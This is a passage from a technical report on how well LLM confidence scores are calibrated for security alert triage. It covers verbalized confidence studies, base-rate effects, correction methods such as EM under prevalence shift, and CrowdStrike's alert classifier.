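| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than a constant confidence level would have, so its confidence held a lot of information about which answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse. Its accuracy hardly rose with its stated confidence, so correcting that confidence could lower its Brier score to about 0.25 but not much further.

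The best models may do well partly because of the mix of questions. A model can recognise that a question about a kiosk is unanswerable and that a calculation is not, and set its confidence accordingly. It would not have this kind of clue when comparing two alerts from the same detector.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, set a task closer to an analyst's work. In September, six leading models answered 41 questions about a fictional collection of financial documents, three times each. In one version, the model had only the documents that held the answer. In the other, it had to find them among all the rest. The table covers the answers that two of the models gave with at least 90% confidence:

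| Model and documents | Answers at 90% or more | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant only | 123 of 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all | 118 of 123 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, relevant only | 97 of 123 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, all | 81 of 118 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

A correction could replace GPT-5.6 Sol's 98% with 82%, but nearly every answer would then have about the same score. Suppose the models have all the documents and a reviewer checks every answer with a confidence score below 90%. For Claude Fable 5, the reviewer would read 37 of 118 answers and find 14 of the 23 wrong ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the reviewer would read five answers and find four of the 26 wrong ones. To find more, the reviewer would have to use small differences between scores in the nineties.

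The grading program marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so the true gap between confidence and accuracy may be smaller than the measured one.

Confidence can be far too high and still be useful for ranking. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model's average estimate for the other 87 was 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%).

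The model's AUROC was 0.714. It solved three of the 61 problems to which it had given less than 70%, and six of the other 26. A mathematician with time for only 26 problems would have done well to pick the ones the model ranked highest, but would have needed to divide its probabilities by about six. With only nine successes, though, a rough 95% interval for the AUROC runs from 0.5 to 0.9, and some of the solved problems shared a method. The model also gave these probabilities before trying the problems. In triage, it would be judging an answer it had already reached, which may be easier.

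### Hard and unfamiliar cases

Overconfidence tends to grow as questions get harder, in both people and LLMs. Michael and colleagues measured this by asking models to guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also stated the chance that their guess would be within a given number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it could be off by 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

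These errors are mostly in the level of confidence. The models' confidence fell as the task got harder, but not by enough. Platt scaling with *A* = 2.26 and *B* = −0.76 would correct both averages.

On some hard questions, however, confidence also stops ranking right answers above wrong ones. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, She, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested an older open model, Qwen2.5-32B, on three sets of 500 medical questions. On questions from the US licensing exam, it was right 72.2% of the time and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.781. On specialist questions with ten options each, it was right 14.8% of the time and the AUROC was 0.506, which is about chance.

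She and her colleagues tried several corrections, some of which can change the order of the scores, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.507. On a smaller sample of the specialist questions, measuring agreement among five sampled answers gave an AUROC of only 0.522, because the model often repeated the same mistake.

Newer models were more accurate, but their stated confidence was not much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Five of them, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1, got between 30.5% and 57.5% of 200 specialist questions right. The AUROCs of their stated confidence ranged from 0.41 to 0.61, give or take about 0.08. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) reports a similar failure on medical images. On a test where two models were right about 20% of the time, no method of obtaining stated confidence had an AUROC above 0.51, though one of those methods had reached 0.926 on another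 test.

Both papers cover only question answering, and neither tested the strongest closed models. If their findings hold in triage, a confidence score could work well on the common alerts that make up most of a validation set and fail on an unfamiliar attack. A correction fitted on the common alerts would make this failure hard to notice, because the average calibration error would be low.

### Confidence in classification

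In triage, the model chooses among the same few labels every time, as it does when judging whether a source supports a claim. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) tested ten leading models on 2,700 such judgments. Each model answered true or false and stated its confidence. Hsiao then used the correct answers to find the confidence cut-off that best separated true claims from false ones.

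For the older models, this cut-off gave better results than the verdicts, so their confidence contained information not reflected in their verdicts. For models released after mid-2025, the difference was close to zero under the best prompt. The newer models' verdicts were therefore more consistent with their stated confidence, but that confidence was not always better calibrated. Calibration error rose from 4.1% for GPT-4o to 9.1% for GPT-5.4, and from 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.1% for Sonnet 4.6.

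That prompt told the model that it had been overconfident in the past and asked it to argue for both answers before choosing. The warning alone reduced calibration error by 4.5 points in older models and 3.6 in newer ones, while arguing for both answers had little effect. A SOC with labelled alerts could get a similar improvement by recalibrating, so the warning is more useful to a SOC that has no labels yet.

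An informative score from an LLM may still be no better than one from a much cheaper model. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), GPT-5.5 ranked 200 cases by how likely they were to end in a finding of a violation, with an AUROC of 0.851. A logistic regression on word frequencies, run through the paper's scoring pipeline, reached 0.831, and the confidence intervals overlapped. These figures can be compared with AUROCs for ranking cases by danger, but not with AUROCs for telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

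### Why reasoning first spoils the label's probability

Khanna and colleagues found with their alert classifier that a label's probability is almost useless as a confidence score once the model has named the answer in its analysis. Michael and colleagues found the same problem with multiple-choice questions.

The model's real uncertainty is about which analysis it will write. Its overall probability of calling an alert malicious is

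P(malicious | alert) = Σ P(analysis | alert) × P(malicious | alert, analysis),

where the sum runs over all the analyses it could write. Suppose 70% of those analyses conclude that the alert is malicious and 30% that it is harmless, and the model then repeats the conclusion with a probability of 0.999. Its overall probability of answering "malicious" is about 0.7, but any single run shows 0.999 for whichever label it reached. Sampling several analyses would recover the 0.7, at several times the cost. Recalibrating the 0.999 would not, because nearly every case has the same score.

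Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, found this pattern in models that check claims against a source. With GPT-4.1-mini, at least 99.4% of the label probabilities were above 0.999. VERDI, published in May, takes its confidence score from the written analysis instead. It measures how many of the steps agree with the final verdict, how one-sided the findings on individual claims are, and how much of the quoted evidence really appears in the source. A logistic regression combines these with simple features such as the length of the analysis. The AUROCs for separating right verdicts from wrong ones were:

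| Model and task | Label probability | VERDI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, news summaries | 0.371 | 0.717 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, general claims | 0.523 | 0.737 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, scientific claims | 0.511 | 0.910 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, news summaries | 0.325 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, general claims | 0.479 | 0.560 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than right ones. In four of six tests on Qwen3.5 models, wrong verdicts also had a higher average probability. Reversing the scores would give Qwen3.5-27B an AUROC of 0.675 on the news summaries, better than VERDI's, but only 0.521 on the general claims. A SOC would need labelled cases of each kind to know whether to reverse the scores.

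Qi and colleagues attribute the extreme probabilities to the answers' fixed JSON format, but they did not test whether the reasoning caused them. The effect also varies between tasks. On seven of the company's own quality checks, GPT-4.1-mini's label probabilities had AUROCs from 0.602 to 0.995, so on some checks they still separated right verdicts from wrong ones very well.

VERDI cannot detect an analysis that is consistent but mistaken. On the general claims, 59% of the wrong verdicts came from analyses in which at least 80% of the steps agreed with the verdict. VERDI's advantage is that it needs no extra model calls and no token probabilities, which are becoming harder to get. Hsiao reports that Anthropic has never provided them for Claude, Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI offers them for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only in some configurations.

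### TypedBench

Typed decision models do not have this problem because they write no analysis. In October 2026, Sharma and colleagues published TypedBench to check whether these models' probabilities are good enough for software to act on. Seven programs generate the test cases, which include support tickets, phishing emails, server logs and requests that may break a company's policy. An explicit rule determines each correct answer, and because the cases are new, no model can have memorised them. Nine groups of tests vary factors such as the wording of the question, the number of options, the information available and how serious mistakes are.

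The test covered Jev, two versions of a small open model called Laya, and three sizes of Kev, an open model based on Qwen3.5. The test tickets and emails are more regular than real text. A small classifier fine-tuned on similar ones answered every question about them correctly, so the scores may be weak evidence of how the models perform on messy records.

Even a perfectly calibrated model would show some ECE by chance. Sharma and colleagues estimated this chance level by simulating outcomes 200 times, using each model's stated confidences as the probabilities. With 500 cases, it ranged from 0.002 to 0.049 depending on the question, so an ECE of 0.03 could indicate poor calibration on one question but be no worse than chance on another. Jev's ECE was 2.2 times the chance level on ticket priority and 4.3 times on phishing.

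The ticket-priority question was the hardest for most models. The rule starts with 0 points for a simple question or comment, 1 for a request, and 2 if the customer is blocked or money is at stake. It adds 1 point if the customer is angry and 1 for a gold or enterprise account, up to 4. An angry enterprise customer who wants to change an email address gets priority 3.

Jev's median accuracy on this question was 87.4%, well above that of the other typed models. But its accuracy ranged from 70.8% to 94.6% when Sharma and colleagues reworded the rule. A SOC that edits its prompt would have to recheck the model's accuracy and refit any correction.

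Jev was underconfident on both tickets and phishing emails, with best temperatures of 0.66 for ticket priority and 0.21 for phishing. However, its confidence ranked its verdicts well. By answering only the 80% of tickets on which it was most confident, it could keep its error rate on priority at or below 5%. Recalibration works best in cases like this, where the order is right and only the level of confidence is wrong. Each question needs its own correction, though, since Jev was overconfident when it classified the intent of messages to an AI assistant.

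Jev's confidence was much less reliable when information was missing. Sharma and colleagues removed the account type from some tickets, so that two priority levels fitted equally well. A calibrated model would have given each about 50%, but Jev still gave its first choice 89% on average. In a SOC, the equivalent would be an alert whose most important log is missing. Recalibration changes all alerts with the same score by the same amount, so it could not lower the score for only those alerts, and the SOC would need a separate check for missing data.

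### When acting on the probabilities cost more

Sharma and colleagues also compared taking the most likely answer with choosing the one with the lowest expected cost, which is at least as good on average if the probabilities are accurate. For ticket priority, they set the cost of each level too low at 2 and each level too high at 1. The costs per 10,000 tickets were:

| Model | Most likely answer | Lowest expected cost |
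|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1,080 | 2,300 |
| Kev, 9 billion parameters | 4,780 | 7,960 |
| Kev, 4 billion | 8,980 | 5,000 |
| Kev, 0.8 billion | 13,580 | 9,860 |

Using the probabilities more than doubled Jev's cost. Under these costs, raising a ticket by one level lowers the expected cost if the chance that it belongs higher is above one third. Because Jev was underconfident, it often gave too much probability to the next level up, and most of the tickets that this rule moved had already been at the right level. For example, if Jev gives level 2 a probability of 65% and level 3 a probability of 35%, the rule raises the ticket to level 3. A temperature of 0.66 would change the probabilities to 72% and 28%, and the ticket would stay at level 2.

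The two smaller Kev models made so many mistakes that even rough probabilities improved their decisions. The same rule can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one. A SOC can find out which applies only by adding up the losses from the resulting decisions on its own labelled cases.

Using a model's probabilities can lower the total penalty for errors even when those probabilities contain no useful information. In the phishing test, a missed attack carried a penalty of 20 and a false alarm a penalty of 1. Using the probabilities cut the 9-billion-parameter Kev's total from 48,800 to 4,860 per 10,000 emails, but flagging every email would also have given 4,860. All three Kev models and one version of Laya ended up at exactly that figure, so using their probabilities was no better than flagging every email.

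## What the base rate does to a verdict and its confidence

Flagging every email did well in Sharma and colleagues' phishing test because 51.4% of the emails were phishing. Flagging nothing would have led to a total penalty of 102,800 per 10,000 emails, far more than flagging everything. With the same penalties per error but only 1% phishing, the total would be 9,900 for flagging everything and only 2,000 for flagging nothing. The base rate also changes how much each verdict can be trusted, even if the model stays the same.

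### What a "malicious" verdict is worth

Suppose a model marks 95% of attacks as malicious (its sensitivity) and 95% of harmless alerts as benign (its specificity). Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alert it calls malicious really is an attack. With a base rate of π,

P(attack | "malicious") = 0.95π / (0.95π + 0.05(1 − π)).

The numerator is the share of all alerts that are attacks the model catches, and the denominator adds the false alarms. In the SOC, the model would flag 95 of the day's 100 attacks and 495 of the 9,900 harmless alerts. Only 95 of those 590 flags, or 16%, are attacks. Here are the results for other base rates:

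| Base rate | "Malicious" verdicts that are right | "Benign" verdicts that are attacks | All verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 5% | 50% | 0.28% | 95% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.053% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.005% | 95% |

The last column never changes, because the model is equally accurate on both kinds of alert. If it gave every verdict a confidence of 95%, its ECE would be zero at every base rate. Yet at a base rate of 0.1%, fewer than one in 50 of its "malicious" verdicts would be right.

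The same calculation is simpler with odds. A "malicious" verdict multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99. Catching every attack would only raise the share of correct flags from 16.1% to 16.8%. To make half the flags correct, the SOC would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to just under 1%.

### Axelsson's argument and its clinical forerunners

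*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about intrusion-detection software. In its example, a small site logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If the software catches both and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, it raises about one false alarm a day, so two thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that share falls to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms are real even when the software catches both intrusions. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of such software more than missed intrusions do.

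This conclusion depends on how people react to false alarms. Under the cost rule, the SOC should read an alert with a 2% chance of being an attack, because that is 20 times its threshold, but Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring such alarms. Nobody had tested this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false.

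An LLM that triages alerts has an easier task than Axelsson's detector, because the detector has already discarded most harmless events. Suppose the detector passes on the 2 intrusions and 100 false alarms. An LLM with 95% sensitivity and specificity would flag 1.9 of the intrusions and 5 of the false alarms on average, so 28% of its flags would be real. It may do worse in practice, because the harmless events that trigger a detector are often those that look most like attacks.

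Clinical psychologists had raised the problem decades earlier. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) asked whether a test leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They wrote that readers could not tell for most published tests, because the studies almost never reported base rates. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen also saw colleagues confuse a sign's sensitivity with the chance that a patient who shows the sign has the condition.

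Doctors often make the same mistake. In a well-known problem by the physician David Eddy, a woman has a 1% risk of breast cancer before a mammogram. The test detects 79.2% of cancers and wrongly suggests cancer in 9.6% of healthy women. *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry* gives her risk after a positive result as 7.7%. But *Explaining computation of predictive values* cites a study in which 95 of 100 physicians put the figure for screening mammography between 70% and 80%. More recently, *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* (2026) found signs of base-rate neglect in many surgeons' answers.

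### Why "benign" verdicts look so accurate

Rarity makes "malicious" verdicts look bad and "benign" ones look excellent. The table compares closing every alert, at a 1% base rate, with closing only the "benign" verdicts of two models, which both have a specificity of 95%:

| What the SOC closes | Alerts closed | Closures that are right | Attacks missed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 99.00% | 100 |
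| "Benign" verdicts, 70% sensitivity | 9,435 | 99.68% | 30 |
| "Benign" verdicts, 95% sensitivity | 9,410 | 99.95% | 5 |

A useless policy and a good one differ by less than one percentage point in precision. A report that "over 99% of closed alerts were benign" could describe any model that does slightly better than chance, so it should also give the share of attacks missed. The policies differ far more in cost. The better model's five misses cost 250,000, about half what it would cost to read the closed alerts. The weaker model's 30 misses cost 1,500,000, about three times the cost of reading them.

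Axelsson noticed this too and called it the base-rate fallacy in reverse. At the example site, software that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of events correctly. Axelsson saw no cause for concern in such figures, which is reasonable if silence only means that nobody gets an extra alarm. Such figures are more of a concern when a "benign" verdict closes an alert that an analyst would otherwise have read.

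The base rate can even change what the SOC needs a model for. At 1%, the model has to find the alerts that are safe enough to close. If the base rate fell to 0.05%, the average alert would no longer be worth reading, so the model would have to find the few that are.

### Correcting for a known base rate

If the base rate changes from π₀ to π₁ and nothing else does, a calibrated score can be corrected with one multiplication:

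new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

Suppose the SOC calibrated its danger score on a test set that was half attacks, and an alert scores 0.95. The odds that it is an attack are then 19 to 1. At a base rate of 1%, the odds fall to 19 × 1/99 = 0.19, a probability of 0.16. Stronger evidence is affected less, so a score of 0.9999 would fall only to 0.99.

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the formula for any number of labels. It multiplies each label's probability by that label's new share of cases divided by its old share, then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

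With two labels, the correction adds a constant to the log-odds, here ln(1/99) = −4.6. The correction is Platt scaling with *A* = 1, so only the cut-off changes. A SOC that closes alerts below a true risk of 0.1% could close any alert with a raw score below 9% on the balanced scale. If it compared the raw scores with 0.1% instead, analysts would read many alerts that were safe to close.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the SOC calibrated its score at a base rate of 1% and attacks then rise to 5% of alerts. An alert with a score of 0.1% now has a risk of 0.52%, about five times the 0.1% limit. The SOC would have to lower its raw cut-off to about 0.02% to stay within that limit.

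### Estimating an unknown base rate

A SOC rarely knows this week's base rate, because nobody has labelled this week's alerts. It can estimate the rate from the share of alerts the model flags. If the model flags 5.9% of them, and is known to flag 95% of attacks and 5% of harmless alerts, the base rate must be (5.9 − 5) / (95 − 5) = 1%.

When attacks are rare, small errors in those known rates change the estimate a lot. If the model actually flags 6% of harmless alerts, it will flag 6.9% of all alerts, and the formula will give 2.1%, double the true figure. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) used the same formula to correct the results of an automatic scorer of chatbot answers. Crayton estimated the scorer's error rates from 48 labelled answers for each of two prompts. The corrected difference between the prompts was 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6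 to 19.7, which is too wide to be useful.

Saerens and colleagues proposed using all the scores, through a method called expectation-maximisation (EM):

1. Take the old base rate as the first guess.
2. Correct every new case's score as if the guess were true.
3. Average the corrected scores, use the average as the next guess, and repeat until it stops changing.

Suppose the SOC's model gives only two scores, calibrated at a base rate of 50%. Of the day's 10,000 alerts, 590 get 95% and the rest get 5%. The average score is 10.3%, which becomes the second guess at the base rate. Correcting the original scores for that guess and averaging again gives 4.6%. Repeating this gives 3.1%, then 2.4%, and the guesses gradually approach the true 1%.

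Saerens and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with a small neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When one class made up only 10% of the new cases, EM estimated its share at 14.7% on average, and the flag-counting method at 18.1%. Correcting the scores with EM raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true share would have given. However, 10% was the lowest share they tested. An error of 4.7 points is tolerable there, but it would be almost five times the size of a 1% base rate.

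They also describe a statistical test for whether the base rate has changed. It detected the change in all 80 runs that had one and raised no false alarms in the ten runs without one. A SOC could use such a test to decide when to label a new sample, although every change in those runs was at least 10 points.

### When the cases themselves change

All these corrections assume that the cases in each class look the same as before and that only the proportions of the classes have changed. Saerens and colleagues need this assumption in their derivation because they use the old scores to work out how typical each new case is of each class.

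A new kind of attack breaks the assumption. Suppose familiar attacks fall from 100 a day to 50, while 150 attacks of a new kind appear that the model scores the same way as harmless alerts. The true base rate has doubled to 2%, but the model now flags only 5.45% of alerts, so both flag-counting and EM put the base rate at 0.5%. The correction would then roughly halve the low danger scores even though the number of attacks had doubled. A hospital would have the same problem with a new disease whose first patients seem to have flu.

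Changes in harmless alerts also bias the methods' estimates. A software update that sets off suspicious-looking alerts would raise the model's scores, and EM would then overestimate the rate of attacks. This error is less dangerous because it sends more alerts to analysts, but it could fill their queue.

The difficulty of the cases can also affect how often a positive verdict is right. Crayton measured the scorer's precision, the share of its positive labels that were right, on two samples of answers to the same neutral prompt. It was 67% on a sample chosen to include many hard cases and 96% on a representative one. Part of such a gap comes from the base rate in each sample, but hard cases can also raise the error rates that the formulas treat as fixed. The lung cancer audit showed that a correction can go badly wrong when patients with the same outcome look different in a new cohort. Here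 too, the SOC needs people to label a random sample of alerts, including closed ones.

### Models with no training base rate

The odds correction also requires the old base rate. For a classifier trained on labelled alerts, this is the share of attacks in its training set. A prompted LLM has no such rate because it wasn't trained on labelled alerts from this SOC. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) substitute the implicit prior, the average probability the model gives each label over a set of unlabelled cases.

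The average probability a model gives a label can be far from that label's true share. On sentences from financial news, Jev gave "neutral" an average probability of 41.0%, although 59.5% of the sentences were neutral.

EM should start from the model's implicit prior, even though that figure is known to be wrong, because the correction needs the model's usual average score as a baseline. Suppose Jev's danger scores averaged 4% last month, when 1% of alerts were attacks. If they still average 4% this month, EM should leave them alone, and it will if it starts from 4%. If it starts from the true 1%, it will treat Jev's usual overestimate as a surge in attacks. Iqbal and colleagues saw this effect on the financial sentences. Under simulated shifts, Jev's ECE was 0.107 without correction, 0.089 after EM with the implicit prior and 0.172 after EM with the true shares.

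### A test of typed decision models

Their study, from October 2026, compared Jev with DeBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that they fine-tuned on each task. They used five public datasets with 3 to 150 classes. Every question offered 3 to 22 options, including the correct one.

To simulate a shift, they drew a new mix of classes at random around the original one and resampled the labelled test items to match it. For their main tests they did this with 50 mixes, and they fixed the tests in advance. The figures below are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks results that remained significant after allowing for all 35 tests in the study:

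| Task | Jev's ECE before the shift | Rise in ECE, Jev minus DeBERTa | Effect of EM on Jev's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | 0.7 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Requests to a home assistant (HWU64) | 3.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Type of question (TREC-6) | 4.2 | +1.0 | −1.1 |
| Financial sentiment (FPB) | 9.5 | +1.7* | −2.7* |
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | 27.9 | −0.8 | −1.8* |

Moderate shifts did little extra damage to Jev. The one significant difference, on financial sentiment, may overstate the effect, because the gap there averaged only 0.4 points across 2,000 mixes. Iqbal and colleagues had also used that dataset's test items while checking their software. Confidence thresholds worked almost as well after the shifts. With a threshold set to accept 80% of answers, Jev's error rate on the accepted financial sentences rose from 20.5% to 20.9% on average.

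Jev's bigger problem was that it was miscalibrated before any shift. On hate speech, it gave almost half the test items a confidence of at least 90% but was right on only 67.4% of them. EM lowered its ECE under shift from 0.271 to 0.254. Recalibrating before EM on 1,921 labelled items, with a temperature and a separate adjustment for each class, lowered it to 0.071. With temperature scaling alone, ECE rose more under shift than it did for the raw scores in 31 of 35 combinations of model and dataset.

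An organisation that has labels could also train its own model. On hate speech, DeBERTa overtook Jev in F1 score, averaged over classes, with between 100 and 250 labels. On the first set of assistant requests, which has 150 classes, DeBERTa was not clearly ahead even with 14,939 labels. Fine-tuning a small part of Qwen3.5-4B, an open LLM, took at most 100 labels to beat Jev on hate speech and financial sentiment.

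Training a model to make decisions in general does not always help. Nimble-9B, an open typed model, was better calibrated on assistant requests than the LLM it was built from, but its F1 score on financial sentiment was 12 points lower, mainly because it labeled many neutral sentences as positive.

### Why moderate shifts say little about rare attacks

The small effects in this study are averages over many mixes. Individual mixes raised the error rate among Jev's accepted answers by up to 22 points on hate speech. Stronger shifts also did more harm, raising Jev's ECE by 2.4 points on question types, compared with 0.4 for DeBERTa, though some other models did worse than Jev.

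The ECE is also a poor measure of harm when one class is rare. The study computed it over all verdicts together, and the model with 95% sensitivity and specificity shows how much miscalibration within a class this can conceal. Some of the simulated mixes must have contained very few cases of some class, and those cases would hardly have affected the average. Iqbal and colleagues did not measure calibration separately for each class, and a SOC would need that information.

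Sharma and colleagues ran a simpler test. They resampled support tickets so that 20%, 50% or 80% came from angry customers. Jev's average probability of anger was close to these shares, at 23%, 50% and 77%, and it answered every ticket correctly. For one version of Laya, the small open model, the average rose only from 14% to 36%, and accuracy fell from 92% to 60%.

Jev did well because the tickets left little doubt about who was angry, and near-certain scores hardly change when the base rate changes. The shift in base rate was also small compared with those in triage. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16. Going from a balanced test set to a queue with 1% attacks divides them by 99, or by 999 if only 0.1% of the queue is attacks.

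The studies are mildly reassuring for a SOC that calibrated its score on its own alerts. If attacks vary between 0.5% and 2% of alerts, the odds change by a factor of about four, and most verdicts will stay the same. But that change can still affect whether the system closes alerts near the 0.1% threshold. If the score was calibrated on a balanced test set, the SOC has to correct it before using it.

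### Telling the model the base rate

A prompt could state that 1% of alerts are attacks and rely on the model to adjust for it. If the model followed Bayes' rule, it would lower an alert's probability of being an attack from 95% to 16% when the stated base rate changed from 50% to 1%.

There is little evidence that models take base rates into account reliably. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi in which GPT-4, now an old model, neglected base rates about as often as people do. It also cites earlier work in which both people and LLMs did better with natural frequencies, such as "10 in 1,000", than with probabilities. Neither result shows how today's models would use a base rate while also reading a long security log.

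People do not always neglect base rates either. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) revisits a 2019 experiment by Cao and colleagues, in which participants judged whether a man or a woman who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor. They combined their prior beliefs with the evidence accurately. Results from textbook problems may therefore not carry over to other tasks, for people or for models.

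Stating a base rate can also do harm when the evidence already settles the answer. Sharma and colleagues included such hints among wordings meant to mislead models. One version of their ticket-priority question added that "1 is the typical answer", although the rule fully determined each ticket's priority. The three misleading wordings lowered Jev's accuracy, but the other two changed how the prompt explained the rule, so the hint may not have caused the drop.

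Stating the base rate in the prompt and also applying the odds correction in software can count the base rate twice, so it is safer to leave it out of the prompt and rely on the correction. Suppose the model only partly allows for a stated rate of 1% and lowers its score from 95% to 60%. If the software then corrects from a 50% base rate to 1%, the score falls to 1.5%, about a tenth of the correct 16%. A SOC that wants to state the base rate in its prompt should therefore fit the correction to scores produced with that prompt.

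## Evidence from security alert triage

A first-tier analyst opens an alert, looks up the accounts, computers and addresses involved, and either closes it as a false alarm or passes it to a more experienced colleague. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou (2026), in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, describe this work at a university SOC where members of their team served as entry-level analysts. The analysts often based the decision on rules of thumb and experience that nobody had written down.

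Most alerts are harmless because detection rules look for patterns that attackers share with ordinary users. SOCs also often make their rules too sensitive, as Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026) note in *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* uses the term "benign trigger" for an alert whose rule correctly matched activity that is legitimate in that organisation. About a third of the alerts in its main test (433 of 1,247) were successful logins to a mail server. To recognise a benign trigger, an analyst or a model may need facts that are not in the logs, such as whether the IT department had planned maintenance that night.

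### CrowdStrike's classifier

The largest recent study, published in July 2026, comes from the security company CrowdStrike. Khanna and colleagues used Windows detections that analysts in a working SOC had labelled malicious or benign. They trained on eight weeks of detections (388,336), set thresholds on the next two weeks (59,162) and tested on the following week (42,686). The test therefore measures how an existing threshold performs on new alerts.

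Khanna and colleagues' classifier is an open model with 30 billion parameters that writes an analysis and then a verdict. Test accuracy was 66.1% with an automatically improved prompt. It rose to 76.0% after fine-tuning on analyses that led to the right verdict, and to 82.6% after reinforcement learning. The confidence score comes from the separately trained judge, which they call a calibrator.

Without training, the judge gave scores that clustered tightly around 0.73. Practically no "benign" verdict reached the threshold for automatic closing, so the system would have closed 0% of the benign detections. With a trained calibrator, it would have closed 39.2% of them, even when the classifier had only the improved prompt. Temperature or Platt scaling could not have produced this difference, so the result supports only the kind of correction that needs hundreds of thousands of labels.

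For comparison, Khanna and colleagues trained the same LLM to give a label without any analysis and used the label's probability as the confidence. They then chose thresholds for both systems so that at least 98% of the "benign" verdicts in the validation weeks were right for the high tier, and at least 95% for the medium tier. Only alerts in the high tier were meant to be closed automatically.

| System and tier | Precision in validation | Precision in test | Benign detections closed in test |
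|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis and calibrator, high | 98.0% | 90.8% | 64.8% |
| Analysis and calibrator, medium | 95.0% | 87.2% | 74.0% |
| Direct label, high | 98.9% | 98.3% | 21.8% |
| Direct label, medium | 95.7% | 89.2% | 75.6% |

Part of the 43-point gain that Khanna and colleagues report (64.8% versus 21.8%) reflects a looser standard, because the two systems had very different precision in the test week. The table implies that about 12.6% of the extra detections the calibrated system closed were malicious. Closing them would be worthwhile only if one missed attack were less of a burden than about eight reviews.

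The direct-label model's medium tier is a fairer comparison. Its precision was 1.6 points lower than the calibrated system's high tier, but it closed 10.8 points more of the benign detections. It also did slightly better than the calibrated system's medium tier on both measures. The study therefore does not show that the calibrator lets a SOC close more benign detections at the same error rate.

The gain is clearer for "malicious" verdicts. At the high tier, the calibrated system found 53.0% of malicious detections with 98.9% precision, while the direct-label model found 34.7% with 98.3% precision. The calibrated system would be a good way to choose which alerts analysts should read first.

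### A threshold that stopped working

The share of malicious detections among automatic closures rose from 2.0% in the validation weeks to 9.2% in the test week. Khanna and colleagues attribute this to a 4.4-point drop in the classifier's accuracy on the newer detections. The direct-label model kept its precision at the high tier, but the share of benign detections above its threshold rose from 7.2% to 21.8%, so its scores had shifted too.

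This is a problem for both correction and certified error rates. A correction fitted on the validation weeks would have presented the closures as 98% safe. With thousands of closures in validation, a Clopper–Pearson bound would have been just as misleading, putting the error rate below about 2.5%. Li points out that a certified abstention layer can be added to any classifier without changing it, but the layer's guarantee would have failed here for the same reason.

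Khanna and colleagues recommend continued monitoring and periodic recalibration. A drop this large would have been easy to find. If 9.2% of closed detections were malicious, a random sample of 100 would contain at least six malicious ones about 90% of the time, compared with only about 2% of the time if the rate were still 2%. At an hour per detection, checking the sample takes one analyst two and a half weeks, or five analysts half a week.

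The study also contains some evidence for fixed rules. An early version of the automatic prompt search produced a prompt full of numeric cut-offs, such as calling a detection benign if its prevalence was 70 or more. This prompt reached about 87.5% accuracy on the validation set, almost the same as the fully trained classifier's 87.7%. Khanna and colleagues rejected it because they considered the rules brittle and the resulting explanations useless to analysts.

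### What a mostly malicious test set means

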